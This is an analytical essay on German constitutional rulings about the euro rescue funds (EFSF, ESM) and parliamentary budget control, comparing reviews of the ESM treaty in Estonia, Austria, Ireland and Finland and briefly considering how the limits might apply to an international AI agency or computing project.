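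A complainant argued that Germany's veto was not secure, because any EU state that adopts the euro can join the ESM and every new member dilutes the others' votes. The Court agreed that Germany could lose its veto this way but thought Germany could prevent it. Accession needs a unanimous decision of the Board of Governors, and so do the treaty changes that follow directly from it. The government can therefore make its consent depend on a higher voting threshold, and it must do so if Germany would otherwise lose its veto. For instance, if Germany's share would fall to 19%, the others would have 81%, and a threshold of 80% would no longer protect the Bundestag. Germany would have to insist on a higher threshold, such as 85%, before letting the new member in.

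So far the German government has not come close to this point. The ESM's page *Bulgaria* shows that four countries have joined the original seventeen members: Latvia, Lithuania, Croatia and, on 29 June 2026, Bulgaria. Germany's share was 26.7062% in January 2026, according to the ESM's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026), and is now 26.5090%. Its subscription is €189.4528 billion, slightly less than in 2012, out of a total of €714.67 billion. For Germany's share to fall to 20%, new members would have to subscribe about €233 billion more, which exceeds the combined subscriptions of France and Spain.

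Bulgaria's accession diluted France's share of the capital from 20.0554% to 19.9072% and raised the other members' combined share from 79.9446% to 80.0928%. A qualified majority required 80%, so France could previously block such decisions alone. If the threshold remains at 80%, it no longer can, although it can still stop an urgent loan under the 85% rule. A German government in the same position would have had to withhold its consent until the members raised the threshold.

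### Late payment and the loss of votes

The veto also depends on Germany paying on time. Under Article 4(8), a member that fails to pay any part of what it owes on its shares or on a capital call loses all its voting rights until it has paid. The suspension is automatic and applies in both boards, even to decisions unrelated to the unpaid sum. The ESM then recalculates the voting thresholds without the defaulting member. If Germany missed a payment, the remaining 72.8536% of the votes would count as the whole, and a qualified majority would need only 58.3% of the original votes.

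While Germany's votes were suspended, the other members could grant new loans, change the conditions of existing ones, add new instruments and make further capital calls. The Bundestag's instructions would have no effect, because the German representative could not vote. Only changes to the authorised capital would still need Germany's agreement, because they require each member to complete its national procedures.

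Germany could hardly contest the suspension in time. The Board of Governors would decide any dispute over it, again without German votes. Germany could go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the Federal Constitutional Court assumed that the suspension would continue until the Court of Justice had ruled.

The Court upheld the treaty even though Article 4(8) can cut off the link between parliament and the fund that the judges regarded as essential. In return, the Bundestag must make sure that Germany can meet every capital call in full and on time, up to its share of the capital. The Court considered a suspension of Germany's voting rights virtually impossible if the Bundestag does this.

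To protect its influence over the ESM, the Bundestag has to arrange for the payment of demands on which it has no vote. Germany must pay a call even if it disputes, for example, the ESM's calculation of its share or whether the conditions for a call exist. In 2012 the Court advised it to pay first and pursue the dispute afterwards. Germany could pay under reservation, offset the sum against other claims or ask for security. This duty limits parliament's freedom over the budget, and it is tolerable mainly because the total is known.

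Payment on time requires both cash and legal authority to spend it. The Bundestag assured the judges that the Finance Agency, which manages the federal government's liquidity, could provide the cash, and they accepted this as a question of fact. As for legal authority, the statute on financing the ESM authorises the finance ministry to give "guarantees" of €168.30768 billion for the callable capital. The Court held that this authorisation did not secure the payments under budget law, because permission to promise money does not create a budget line from which to pay it.

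The finance minister can approve unforeseen spending under Article 112, but the Federal Constitutional Court found this an unreliable way to cover a capital call. The legal basis and maximum amount of a call are known in advance, so the minister would struggle to argue that the expense was unforeseen. Emergency spending also excludes parliament altogether, and the Court has long given precedence to a supplementary budget, which both chambers can debate.

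A supplementary budget may take too long to pass. The Bundesrat has up to three weeks to comment on one, while an emergency capital call falls due after seven days. The judges did not rule out passing a budget within a week if everyone cooperated, but they doubted that this would work every time, because it depends on the political balance in both chambers.

The Court held that foreseeable payments must go into the regular budget, because existing principles of budget law require the budget to be complete and its estimates to be honest. The legislature must make a sound forecast of how likely the ESM is to call for money, when it might do so and how much it might call for, and must budget accordingly. The Court pointed to information that makes such forecasts possible, including the members' debt ratios and the dates on which their bonds mature. It did not require the 2013 budget to authorise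 €190 billion in spending, with the money held in cash until the ESM called it, as one complainant had wanted.

For the time being, the legislature forecast that Germany would have to pay only its share of the paid-in capital. The 2012 and 2013 budgets covered four of the five instalments, and the government planned the last for 2014. In a letter of October 2012, the finance ministry had written that it expected no calls on the callable capital and would adapt its budget measures to the amount and date of any call. The complainant saw this as a failure to take precautions, but the Court did not object to the forecast.

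An unexpected emergency call remains a weak point. If the budget contains nothing for callable capital, Germany would have to rely on the two routes that the Court had just found unreliable. The ESM's procedures make such a surprise less likely. If its risk committee doubts that a borrower will repay on time and sees a danger to the fund's payments, it must notify the Managing Director, who immediately informs the Board of Directors in confidence. The German government would then probably have some time before the seven days began, and it generally has to seek funds once a call is foreseeable. But the Court did not say what Germany should do if the warning comes too late.

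### New capital needs new consent

A capital increase, unlike a capital call, raises the amount that members have promised. Under Article 10, the Board of Governors reviews at least every five years whether the authorised capital is adequate and may decide to change the amount. That decision must be unanimous and takes effect only after the members have completed their national procedures. The German legislature also required a federal statute to authorise the additional capital.

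A complainant argued that this gave parliament only the appearance of full control. If a country as large as Italy got into difficulty, €700 billion might not be enough. Because the members had founded the ESM to safeguard the stability of the euro area, the treaty could be read in light of that purpose as obliging them to give the ESM whatever it needed to do so. The Bundestag would then still vote on the increase, but international law would require it to approve.

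The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that members had an unwritten duty to increase the fund's capital. Article 10 provides that the board "may" change the capital, and the judges saw no reason to go beyond the wording. The procedure also requires unanimity and national ratification, which would make little sense if the members were already obliged to agree. The treaty evidently leaves the matter to new political decisions in each state. Finally, the Court relied on the interpretative declaration, in which the members had stated that they owed no more than their portion of the capital. This ruled out any duty to increase it, even to stabilise the euro.

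The amount might also rise because the ceiling in Article 8(5) refers to the *issue price* of the shares, which the Board of Governors can set above their nominal value of €100,000. At an issue price of €150,000, Germany would owe 50% more for each share. In 2012 the judges concluded that this could affect only new shares issued after a capital increase, because the treaty fixes the price of the original ones. The Board's decision to set a higher price must also be unanimous.

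The German statute did not mention such price decisions, however, so the Court read the statute's general clause on overall budgetary responsibility as requiring the Bundestag's prior approval. A resolution of the full chamber is enough, because on this view the constitution requires parliament to decide, but not always by passing a law.

Some complainants and the Die Linke group wanted capital increases to require a two-thirds majority. The Court declared these claims inadmissible, but added that it saw no basis for them. An increase neither amends the Basic Law nor changes it by transferring powers to the EU, and the majority that parliament needs does not depend on the sum at stake. A simple majority can therefore raise Germany's ceiling, within the ultimate limit that applies to any commitment.

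### Leaving the fund

The ESM treaty has no withdrawal clause. This seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's concern for future parliaments, since a later Bundestag that disapproved of the fund would have no agreed way to leave it. Some complainants objected that Germany was sharing liability for other countries' debts indefinitely.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law did not require the rescue fund treaty to include an exit clause, because Germany's liability was capped. The treaty's entry into force did not set off an irreversible series of payments. Germany owed only its subscribed capital, and any further obligation would need a new decision by the Bundestag. A later majority could refuse to increase the €190 billion commitment, though it could not withdraw it. It could also instruct the German representative to vote against every new loan, which would reduce the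 risk of further capital calls without a formal exit.

In 2014 the judges added, in a single sentence and without giving a legal basis, that members could withdraw from the ESM even without an express rule. This is less certain than the judges made it sound, because the general law of treaties allows withdrawal without an exit clause only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The Court did not have to settle the matter, since the cap already supported its conclusion.

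The clauses the Court reviewed still appear to be in force. In 2021 the members signed an agreement to reform the treaty, but Italy has not ratified it, according to the entry *Agreement amending the Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The reasoning on withdrawal would not easily apply to an organisation without a ceiling on its members' liabilities. If membership alone can create new debts every year, a later Bundestag cannot limit them by refusing its consent, and the right to leave may be its only remaining control.

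## The case for stricter limits and the case against judicial limits

The rulings satisfied few people who had taken sides beforehand. Observers had widely predicted a "conditional yes" to the ESM, according to *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, but a considerable part of the German population had hoped the judges would stop it. The complainants thought the Court's conditions were too weak to protect later parliaments. Some lawyers thought judges should not set such conditions at all, and two of the Court's own members supported them in January 2014, in a related case about the European Central Bank.

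### Half a budget promised in advance

Gauweiler objected in 2011 that the two guarantee statutes undermined the yearly budget. The Basic Law has parliament set revenue and spending year by year, so that each majority can choose its own priorities. The €170 billion of guarantees could use up more than half of one year's budget in advance. Gauweiler read Article 115 as allowing only guarantees on the scale of ordinary budget items, because its drafters did not have such large sums in mind. He admitted that Germany was unlikely to have to pay the full amount, but argued that a responsible parliament has to prepare for that possibility and that doing so would leave little money for the state's other tasks.

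Hankel and his fellow complainants added that Germany could not honour the guarantees without borrowing. In the ESM case, Die Linke argued that from 2016 the debt brake would stop the Bundestag from covering deficits with loans. If both were right, Germany would have to fund a large payment from taxes or by cutting other spending, and Hankel's group predicted cuts to pensions and social benefits. The debt brake is less strict than Die Linke suggested, since it permits small deficits and, in emergencies, larger ones.

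The government replied that Article 115 sets no numerical limit and does not tie guarantees to the size of customary budget items, so both sides were relying on the same gap in the text. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the Basic Law does not restrict conventional guarantees because they carry no extraordinary risk, whereas guarantees that keep other states solvent can carry such risk. This supported Gauweiler's claim that the statutes were something new, but not his objection to the amount. The judges refused to use half the federal budget as a benchmark. They accepted the legislature's expectation that Germany could absorb even a total loss through higher revenue, lower spending and long-term bonds, perhaps with some harm to growth and creditworthiness.

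The Court's answer is convincing on the fear that a single loss would paralyse the state, because a government can spread a €170 billion loss over decades by issuing bonds. It is less convincing on Gauweiler's complaint about later majorities, who would have to service those bonds without having voted for the guarantee. But ordinary public debt also burdens later majorities in this way, and the Basic Law permits it within limits.

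### Choosing under pressure

Gauweiler's doubts about the German veto were part of a broader argument about what counts as a decision. He argued that in a parliamentary democracy, members debate several courses of action and the majority picks one. In May 2010 the government told the Bundestag that a refusal would end in catastrophe. In his view, a parliament in that position does not choose between policies, even if it votes. He also suspected that the government had helped cause the emergency by failing to act earlier, and he cited respected economists who would have preferred Greece's creditors to take a loss.

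The Bundestag's lawyers told the Court that parliament and government were responsible for the stability of the currency and that judges could not relieve them of this responsibility. They also warned that a ruling against the rescue might set off a new financial crisis. The Court did not separately address the claim of compulsion.

Taken literally, Gauweiler's argument would disqualify most emergency legislation, since parliaments usually pass it because the alternative looks terrible. The argument is more convincing if it is limited to cases where a realistic alternative exists but the government presents only one option, because members then cannot weigh the two. Imposing losses on creditors was such an alternative, at least in principle. Private holders of Greek bonds took heavy losses in March 2012, though by then the euro states had a rescue fund to limit the damage elsewhere.

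By 2014 Gauweiler could cite a loan that the ESM itself had made, to Cyprus. Under the ESM treaty, the finance ministers first decide in principle whether to help a state, and the European Commission negotiates the terms only after that. In April 2013 the German finance ministry asked the Bundestag to approve both steps for Cyprus at once, after the terms had been negotiated and the euro finance ministers had reached a political agreement. Gauweiler argued that a finished programme puts members of the Bundestag under "massive, inescapable pressure to approve". The treaty also allows help only where it is indispensable to the stability of the euro area *as a whole*, and he thought it absurd to claim this of Cyprus. He argued that if the possible psychological effects of any insolvency were enough, the test would no longer exclude any state.

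Another group of complainants objected that members had received the proposal, with its 26 attachments, only three days before the vote. The government defended the combined procedure as a way to save time. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to issue an injunction on 17 April 2013, and the Bundestag approved the loan the next day, according to the court's 2014 judgment.

The Cyprus argument is harder to dismiss than the one from 2010, because it concerns a safeguard in the treaty itself. A vote on whether to help at all matters more before the negotiations than after them. Still, the Bundestag could legally have refused, and a majority that disliked the procedure could have insisted on two separate votes.

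### From three years to no end date

In 2011 the complainants described the rescue as the beginning of a "transfer union", in which euro states would permanently pay for each other. Gauweiler argued that a government that must bear its own debts has a reason to borrow carefully, but that once other states have stepped in, it can overspend in the hope that they will do so again. The Bundesbank shared some of this concern. It told the Court that the decisions of May 2010 were, on the whole, economically defensible, but that they put considerable strain on the foundations of the monetary union.

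The government answered that these were time-limited emergency measures that the euro states could end early. It promised to oppose any attempt to turn them into a permanent transfer union. But EU leaders had already agreed in October 2010 to create a permanent crisis mechanism. The finance ministers signed the first version of the ESM treaty on 11 July 2011, six days after the Court's hearing on the temporary fund.

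The lawyers Christoph Degenhart and Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former justice minister, brought the mass complaint against the ESM. Their clients argued that the treaty created an automatic liability that future parliaments could not escape. They made a similar objection to the fiscal compact, a parallel treaty on budget discipline that also has no exit clause, and wrote that democracy "means ruling for a limited period of time". According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the government replied that states often conclude important treaties without an end date, that the members can always end such a treaty by agreement, and that a fundamental change of circumstances may allow one of them to withdraw.

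The complainants were right that the temporary fund would lead to a permanent one. Their prediction of an uncontrolled liability was less accurate, because the ESM has a ceiling and Germany must agree to each loan. Whether the ESM amounts to a transfer union depends largely on whether the loans are repaid, because a low-interest loan benefits the borrower much less than a gift does.

The same dispute arose again over the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which the EU financed with €750 billion of joint debt. The Court upheld German participation in December 2022, with Judge Peter Müller dissenting. In *Federal Constitutional Court allows Corona Recovery Fund*, Lucke (2022), an economist and the main complainant, accused the Court of having "ducked away" from the difficult questions. The judges had doubted in several respects whether the borrowing was lawful, but allowed it because they saw no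 obvious breach. Lucke called the Court's conditions for future borrowing "elastic" and expected the EU to run up more debt indirectly. He did welcome the requirement that the Bundestag approve every new round of debt and the ban on permanent liability for other countries' debts, though he thought the EU treaties already contained that ban.

### A limit without a text

Critics on the other side argue that the rulings went too far. In their view, a statute that fixes the amount of a guarantee meets every requirement of Article 115, so a court that demands more is making constitutional law itself. The judges came close to conceding this point on the size of guarantees when they wrote in 2011 that it was "questionable" whether the principle of democracy yields any judicially enforceable limit on their amount.

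The Federal Constitutional Court found some support in Article 23, which ties European integration to the unamendable core in Article 79(3). The Court held that, at least in this context, a parliament can violate that core well before any threat of a totalitarian seizure of power. This addresses the possible objection that Article 79(3) is meant to stop dictators and has little to do with loan guarantees.

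The missing text is a bigger problem for some of the Court's rules than for others. The ban on blank authorisations goes only slightly beyond what Article 115 already requires. The requirement that parliament approve each large aid measure goes further, but it leaves the outcome to parliament. A maximum amount would take the decision away from parliament altogether. The judges had the least text to rely on for such a limit and were most cautious about it.

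### Voters against the majority

The ten scholarly critics whom the Court cited in 2011 included Christian Tomuschat and Brun-Otto Bryde, who wrote after the Maastricht judgment, and Christoph Schönberger and Martin Nettesheim, who wrote after the Lisbon judgment. Nettesheim later represented the Bundestag in the ESM proceedings, together with Christoph Möllers. A constitutional complaint normally protects a person whom the state has wronged. The critics could say that citizens who had lost a political argument were instead using it to reopen that argument in court. The Bundestag's lawyers made much the same point in 2011, when they accused the complainants of acting as "champions of the public".

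The Court relied on its view that the right to vote means little once parliament has permanently given away its core powers, since electing someone else cannot bring them back. This is a good answer for an irreversible loss of power but a weaker one for a commitment that is merely large, since a new majority can still change policy around it. The judgment does not name the one judge who voted against admitting the complaints or give that judge's reasons.

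The Court has kept this right of complaint fairly narrow. In the ESM case it refused to let voters challenge the division of work between the full Bundestag and the budget committee. Gauweiler had argued that citizens can follow a debate only if it is held in the full chamber. The judges answered that even a majority decision by the committee meets the democratic minimum that Article 79(3) protects, and that members of parliament could bring such disputes themselves. They also rejected the complaints about inflation and the legal immunity of ESM officials.

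The central-bank case concerned a plan that no German statute had authorised. On 6 September 2012, six days before the first ESM ruling, the European Central Bank announced that it might buy unlimited amounts of the bonds of euro states taking part in a rescue programme. With no statute to challenge, the complainants attacked the failure of the government and the Bundestag to do anything about the plan. In an order of 14 January 2014 the judges held, by six votes to two, that voters may demand a response if an EU body manifestly exceeds its powers in a way that shifts the balance between the EU and its members. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Principal proceedings ESM/ECB* (2014), a press release on the order, describes this as a right to have parliament and government actively consider how to restore the proper distribution of powers and decide what to do.

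*Rebels Without a Cause* points out that the dissenters, Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff and Michael Gerhardt, were the panel's two senior judges. Gerhardt feared that the new right would lead to a general right to have the laws enforced, which the Basic Law does not contain. He asked why ordinary democratic means, such as elections, petitions, parties and the media, should not be enough. The Bundestag had heard the president of the European Central Bank, and the public had debated the issue intensively. If the Bundestag then accepted the bond programme "with open eyes", it was exercising its democratic responsibility.

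Gerhardt's reasoning can also be used to answer Gauweiler, because a majority that knows the risks and approves a rescue has made a choice, even if it disliked the alternatives. But Gerhardt's dissent does not support those who reject all judicial limits. He found it plausible to give every citizen an enforceable right against a breach of the unamendable core, in which he included parliament's budgetary autonomy, but he objected to extending the right beyond that core.

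### What judges can assess, and whom they affect

Lübbe-Wolff began by warning that a court may exceed its powers "in an effort to secure the rule of law". Voters cannot remove judges, she argued, so judges may decide only by legal rules, and the more serious and irreversible the consequences of a ruling, the clearer those rules have to be. Germany could have responded to the bond programme with anything from a statement of disapproval to leaving the monetary union, and she found no rule in the constitution for choosing among these. Wendel's *Exceeding Judicial Competence in the Name of Democracy* took up the charge in its title. The article discussed the order, in which the Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union for the first time.

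The rescue-fund cases did not have quite this problem, because the judges had specific statutes and treaty clauses in front of them and could say what was wrong with a clause and how to fix it. Judges are also good at noticing when two articles of a treaty conflict, as they did with the ESM's liability ceiling, but they are much less able to say whether a country can afford €190 billion or how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed with its critics on this point, holding that it may not substitute its own expertise for the legislature's judgment about the risk of having to pay, the future of the budget or the strength of the economy.

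Lübbe-Wolff thought that restraint of this kind comes too late. In her dissent from the Federal Constitutional Court's order, she wrote that a court that accepts a case and then applies a lenient standard will usually give the measure "some kind of benediction". She would rather have turned this central-bank case away without review. Lucke, who wanted stricter review, complained that the Court had raised serious doubts about the recovery fund and then approved it anyway. Both disliked a process in which judges examine a measure only lightly and the government can afterwards point to their approval.

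Her other argument was that the Court's decisions affect people outside Germany. The future of the euro might depend on a few independent German judges whose legitimacy comes from German law, which she called an "anomaly of questionable democratic character". The Court had similar leverage in the ESM case because the treaty could not enter into force without Germany's share of the capital, so the judges' condition became a condition for every other member. The same demand from a small state's constitutional court would have had much less effect.

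This leverage came from Germany's share as well as from the Court. Any government with a veto over a new treaty can ask for changes, and the Bundestag could have refused its approval until the other members clarified the ceiling. But a court cannot bargain as a government can. If the other members had rejected the interpretative declaration, German negotiators would have had no authority to offer them something else. The members did agree on a text within two weeks. The leverage is more troubling where a common institution already exists, as in the central-bank case, because other countries then depend on arrangements that a German ruling might disrupt. The Court of Justice upheld the bond programme in 2015, and the German judges accepted that ruling a year later.

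### Whether the limits are empty

Many suspect that the limits in the case law have no practical effect. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the aid to Greece, the EFSF, the ESM and, a decade later, the recovery fund, and none of its judgments made a rescue smaller. Its press release on the first ESM ruling, *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012), calls the applications "unsuccessful for the most part".

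However, the court's conditions changed the law. They made the budget committee's prior consent compulsory for most EFSF guarantees and secured a binding ceiling on what Germany owes the ESM. The 2014 judgment added a duty to budget for foreseeable capital calls.

The rulings also influenced later statutes. In February 2012 the Court gave its final ruling on the small panel for urgent or confidential EFSF decisions, which it had suspended the previous autumn. The ESM statute of that June reserves new loans for the full Bundestag and lets a special committee decide only when purchases of government bonds on the secondary market must stay secret. When the first draft of this statute reached the Bundestag in March, the section on parliament's rights was still blank, and Gauweiler called it "an empty shell". The blank section shows that members had not yet settled these rights when the February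 ruling came out. The government later defended the finished statute by citing that ruling and the 2011 judgment. The Bundestag might have given itself similar rights anyway, so they cannot be credited entirely to the Court.

The charge that the limits are empty is therefore wrong about procedure but mostly right about amounts. A government that wants a rescue must now define it, cap it and win a vote for it, and the Court has intervened when one of these was missing. But the Court has not so far stopped a majority that meets these conditions from promising any particular sum. The complainants regard this as a failure because they wanted protection from the majority itself, while people who think elected politicians should decide what a country can afford see it as the rulings' main merit.

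That disagreement is about what democracy requires, so evidence will not settle it, but evidence can help with three narrower disputes. The first is whether the rules the Court developed for the euro extend to other international bodies or have counterparts in other countries. The second is how large a commitment can become, and how long it can last, before it takes away a later parliament's choices. The third is whether a vote in the Bundestag gives members real control over a commitment or only records their consent to what the government has already agreed.

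## Whether the limits apply outside the euro area and outside Germany

The rescue funds had only European members and existed to protect a shared currency. An international AI agency or computing project would more likely rest on an ordinary treaty among states from several continents. The rulings matter to such a body only if the German judges would apply their rules to treaties unrelated to the EU. If the other members' constitutions don't contain similar limits, Germany would be alone in negotiating for ceilings and parliamentary votes.

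### Treaties without a link to the EU

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2011) set out the limits on the Bundestag in general terms. Parliament must approve every large aid measure "on the international or European Union level", and the ban on permanent liability for other states' decisions covers mechanisms under international treaties of any kind. The limits rest on the right to vote and the principle of democracy, which apply to every German statute. A commitment that emptied the budget would harm voters equally whether the money went to Luxembourg or to Beijing.

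Most of the narrower passages come from the part of the judgment about who may complain. There the judges extended the voter's protection "at all events" to treaties linked to the EU's institutions. They added that voters can challenge only structural changes in the organisation of government, such as those that may occur when Germany transfers sovereign powers to the EU. A voter who challenged a treaty with no European link would therefore first have to persuade the Court to hear the case. The words "at all events" set a minimum, so the judges could extend the protection to other treaties, but they have not promised to.

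Even if the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear voters, a parliamentary group could still challenge the treaty through a dispute between state organs. In 2014 the court examined part of such a case, brought by Die Linke against the ESM, on the merits.

Some of the reasoning on the merits is European too, because the judges supported the ban on shared liability with rules in the EU treaties. A global treaty would usually contain no such rules. But the judges derived the ban from democracy before they cited the EU rules, so without those rules the argument would be weaker but still rest on democracy.

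The remark that conventional guarantees carry no extraordinary risk is harder to interpret, because the judges did not define "conventional". They feared, for example, that the government could give substantial guarantees without asking the Bundestag, and that only the conduct of other states would determine when Germany had to pay. This could happen without a common currency, because a guarantee for the debts of states outside Europe could be just as large and just as far beyond German control.

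### The IMF and development banks

Germany has long belonged to organisations that can lend its money even when it objects. The IMF finances its loans mainly from quotas, the sums its members subscribe. Its executive board approves loans by majority, and Germany has a little over 5% of the votes. The Bundesbank provides the German quota, so the money does not pass through the federal budget. The IMF cannot raise a member's quota without that member's consent.

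The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank in Beijing that Germany joined as a founding member, is closer in structure to the ESM. Germany subscribed about $4.5 billion of its capital. A fifth of this is paid-in capital, and the bank may call the rest if it needs the money to meet its liabilities. The bank's founding treaty limits each member's liability to the unpaid part of its shares and does not oblige any member to join a capital increase. Germany has roughly 4% of the votes, far too few to block a loan, and the Bundestag does not vote on individual projects.

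Germany could not keep either membership if the requirements for the ESM applied in full, because it has no veto in either organisation and parliament does not consent to each use of the money. The Court has had little occasion to comment on this. In 2010 Hankel and his fellow complainants also challenged Germany's part in persuading the IMF to support Greece. The IMF contributed €30 billion. The judges examined only the two guarantee statutes, so they never considered whether the Bundestag should also have voted on the IMF's share.

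German practice therefore fits a reading in which some limits depend on the size of the commitment. The bans on blank authorisations and on unlimited, uncontrollable liability would apply to any treaty. The requirement that parliament consent to each disposal would apply only to commitments so large that they could affect the structure of its budget power, which is how the 2011 judgment describes them. Germany's callable capital in the Beijing bank is about a fiftieth of its callable capital in the ESM. Practice is weaker evidence than a ruling, since an unlawful arrangement can continue for decades if nobody challenges it. But if the consent requirement applied to commitments of any size, the judges would have made several existing memberships unconstitutional without saying so.

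Ginter (2013), in *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia*, offers a scale that fits this reading, ranking payments by how much they affect a parliament. A fixed payment already in the budget has hardly any effect. Small payments that the parliament cannot foresee have more, and large but capped payments have more still. Payments that are neither foreseeable nor capped have the most, and can force a parliament to reopen its whole budget when a notification arrives from abroad. The development bank belongs near the lower end, and the ESM among the large capped commitments.

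The same distinction came up in the Supreme Court of Estonia's ruling on the ESM, *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-6-12* (2012). The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who guards the constitution, conceded that Estonia could not stop the IMF from lending to anyone. But Estonia's IMF contribution was about €108 million, or 0.7% of GDP, while the ESM could cost it 8.5% of GDP.

Small commitments can also add up. In *Perustuslakivaliokunnan lausunto 13/2012 vp* (2012), Finland's Constitutional Law Committee, the parliamentary committee that reviews bills for their constitutionality, counted the country's IMF quota together with its rescue loans and guarantees, its ESM share and the risks from the European Central Bank's stabilisation measures. On this approach, a liability counts whether or not it comes from a European body, because it falls on the same budget. The German ban on a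 series of measures that together create an incalculable burden suggests the same approach.

For an AI body outside the EU, the size and form of Germany's commitment would probably matter more than the lack of a European link. This is an inference, since no German court has applied the rules to such a body. A modest, capped share would probably need little more than an Act of Assent, while an uncapped share would conflict with the 2011 rules wherever the organisation had its seat.

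### Four other countries and the same treaty

Reviewers in at least four other countries examined the ESM treaty in 2012 and 2013. All allowed it, but they applied different tests.

| Country | Who raised the issue | Main test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | The Chancellor of Justice | Whether the loss of parliamentary control is proportionate to its purpose | Request dismissed by 10 votes to 9 |
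| Austria | The provincial government of Carinthia | Whether the treaty transfers more than "individual sovereign rights" | Applications dismissed |
| Ireland | Thomas Pringle, a member of parliament | Whether the treaty diminishes sovereignty and so needs a referendum | Constitutional challenge rejected in the High Court; Supreme Court referred questions of EU law |
| Finland | The government, by submitting its bill | Whether the burden on parliament's powers is heavy enough to require a two-thirds majority | Simple majority sufficient; 3 of 16 committee members dissented |

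The closest comparison with Germany is Estonia, because the dispute there was about a protection that Germany had and Estonia lacked.

### Members that can be outvoted

In an emergency, most ESM members lack the veto that the German judges required. In 2012, only Germany, France and Italy had enough votes to block an urgent loan alone under the 85% rule. The six largest members could approve a loan even if the other eleven objected.

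Estonia held 0.186% of the ESM's capital and could owe up to €1.302 billion. The Chancellor of Justice, Indrek Teder, challenged only the emergency procedure. He argued that a general promise of strict conditions could not justify so large a commitment in advance. In his view, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, had to be able to influence the terms of each loan through the government, and it could do so only if the ESM decided unanimously.

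The Supreme Court of Estonia agreed that the procedure interferes with parliament's financial powers. Estonia could vote against a loan, be outvoted, and later have to pay if the borrower defaulted. The judges also accepted that ratification would restrict future parliaments, which can cut ordinary spending more easily than they can leave a treaty. Their analysis resembles the German one up to this point, but the German judges required the Bundestag to keep control, while the Estonian majority asked whether there was a good enough reason for the Riigikogu to lose some of it.

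To answer this, the majority used a proportionality test, which courts usually apply to restrictions on individual rights. It accepted the stability of the euro area as a legitimate aim. Estonia had adopted the euro in 2011, and without a stable economy the state could not raise the revenue it needs to protect its citizens' rights. The majority also found that the procedure helped achieve that aim, because it allowed the fund to act when members could not agree.

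The majority next considered necessity, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. A higher threshold would help Estonia only if it exceeded 99.814%, which in practice means unanimity, and the procedure was designed to avoid unanimity. Finally, the majority weighed the interference against the aim. It found the interference not very serious because the European Commission and the European Central Bank must first agree that there is an emergency, the fund pays out loans in instalments, and losses reduce its reserves and paid-in capital before members have to pay more. It added that a veto would not help the Riigikogu predict whether a borrower would repay.

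Nine of the nineteen judges voted against the decision. Tambet Tampuu thought the proportionality test unsuitable for a dispute that did not concern individual rights. Jüri Ilvest wrote that sovereignty "is not an object of trade" that one parliament can give up in the hope that the next will bargain some of it back. Six other dissenters complained that nobody had given the court an adequate economic analysis of what the ESM, or the emergency vote, would achieve. Ginter, who had advised the court as an expert, shares this criticism. He also thinks the majority overlooked the EU's voting rules as an alternative. Those rules require the support of a majority of states as well as a large share of the population, which would have protected small members without giving any of them a veto.

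The dissenters' point about evidence is strong, because a court can hardly call a measure necessary without knowing what it achieves. A broad aim such as financial stability could also justify almost any fund. The majority held that the size of the obligation did not in itself make the interference serious. The German judges at least recognised an ultimate limit, although they have never found that a commitment exceeded it.

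Still, the Estonian approach can deal with members that have no veto, for which the German rulings offer no ready answer. Ginter points out that members without a veto in the emergency procedure cannot meet the German criteria. Germany could be in the same position in a global organisation with weighted votes, where its share might be closer to 5% than to 27%. If it joined an AI computing project on such terms and the sums were very large, the German judges would have to insist on unanimity, accept a strict cap instead of a veto, or start weighing the loss of control against the project's benefits.

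### A ceiling shared by all

The reviewers were closest on the maximum liability. In July 2012 the Estonian majority read the treaty as limiting Estonia's payments to €1.302 billion even if other members defaulted, and did not ask the other members for any assurance. Villu Kõve voted with the majority but wrote that this reading did not convince him. Two months later the German judges had the same doubt and allowed ratification only if it was removed.

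Austria also benefited from the joint interpretative declaration, which the members had issued to meet the German court's condition. The Carinthian government, led according to Kröger and Mair by a governor from the FPK, a regional right-wing party, challenged the treaty in October 2012, after the declaration was issued. It argued that the increased capital call exposed Austria to unlimited further payments. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2013) answered by quoting the declaration, which limited Austria's liability to its subscription of about €19.5 billion.

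Carinthia objected that the Austrian parliament had never approved the declaration. In its April 2013 press release, the Austrian Constitutional Court explained that no new vote was needed, because the declaration did not change the fund and only secured the meaning that parliament had assumed when it approved the treaty.

For capital calls that do not need Austria's consent, the Austrian judges, like the German judges, relied on parliament's influence over the loans that cause the losses. This argument is less convincing for Austria, which held 2.78% of the capital and could not block an emergency loan.

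The Finnish Constitutional Law Committee's reasoning has a similar weakness. It relied partly on the rule that the Board of Governors decides capital calls unanimously, but that rule covers only general calls. The committee did acknowledge that parliament's formal power to approve each payment in the budget means less once the fund's decision binds Finland internationally. The emergency procedure lets a majority approve loans, but the committee was reassured because the majority cannot raise any member's maximum liability and because the fund must set money aside to cover the risks of an emergency loan.

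### What a larger majority can approve

The courts mostly left the economic decision to politicians. Carinthia argued that Austria had joined the fund without fundamental economic research and that the necessary savings would conflict with the constitutional aim of sustainable budgets. The Austrian Constitutional Court replied that Carinthia was in effect claiming another policy would have been more sensible, which was not for judges to assess. It also found that the fund's powers stayed within the permitted transfer of "individual sovereign rights" because they served a limited purpose.

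Parliament's rights were less controversial in Austria than in Germany because the Austrian legislature had written them into the constitution. Articles 50a to 50d, which took effect together with the ESM treaty, list the ESM decisions that need parliamentary approval and require the minister to keep parliament informed. The Austrian judges could therefore cite a constitutional text, which the German judges did not have, when they rejected the claim that every ESM decision needs approval.

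Finland has no constitutional court. *The Euro Crisis and Its Constitutional Consequences for Finland* (Leino and Salminen, 2013) describes the Constitutional Law Committee as the main check on whether laws and international obligations are constitutional. Its members are politicians who hear legal experts, so they could examine the financial risk more freely than a court. They considered the amount, the likelihood of losses, the level of public debt and whether the state could still perform its constitutional duties if the worst happened. Finland's share was €12.58 billion, which the committee thought very large compared with the annual budget but not large enough to require a special majority.

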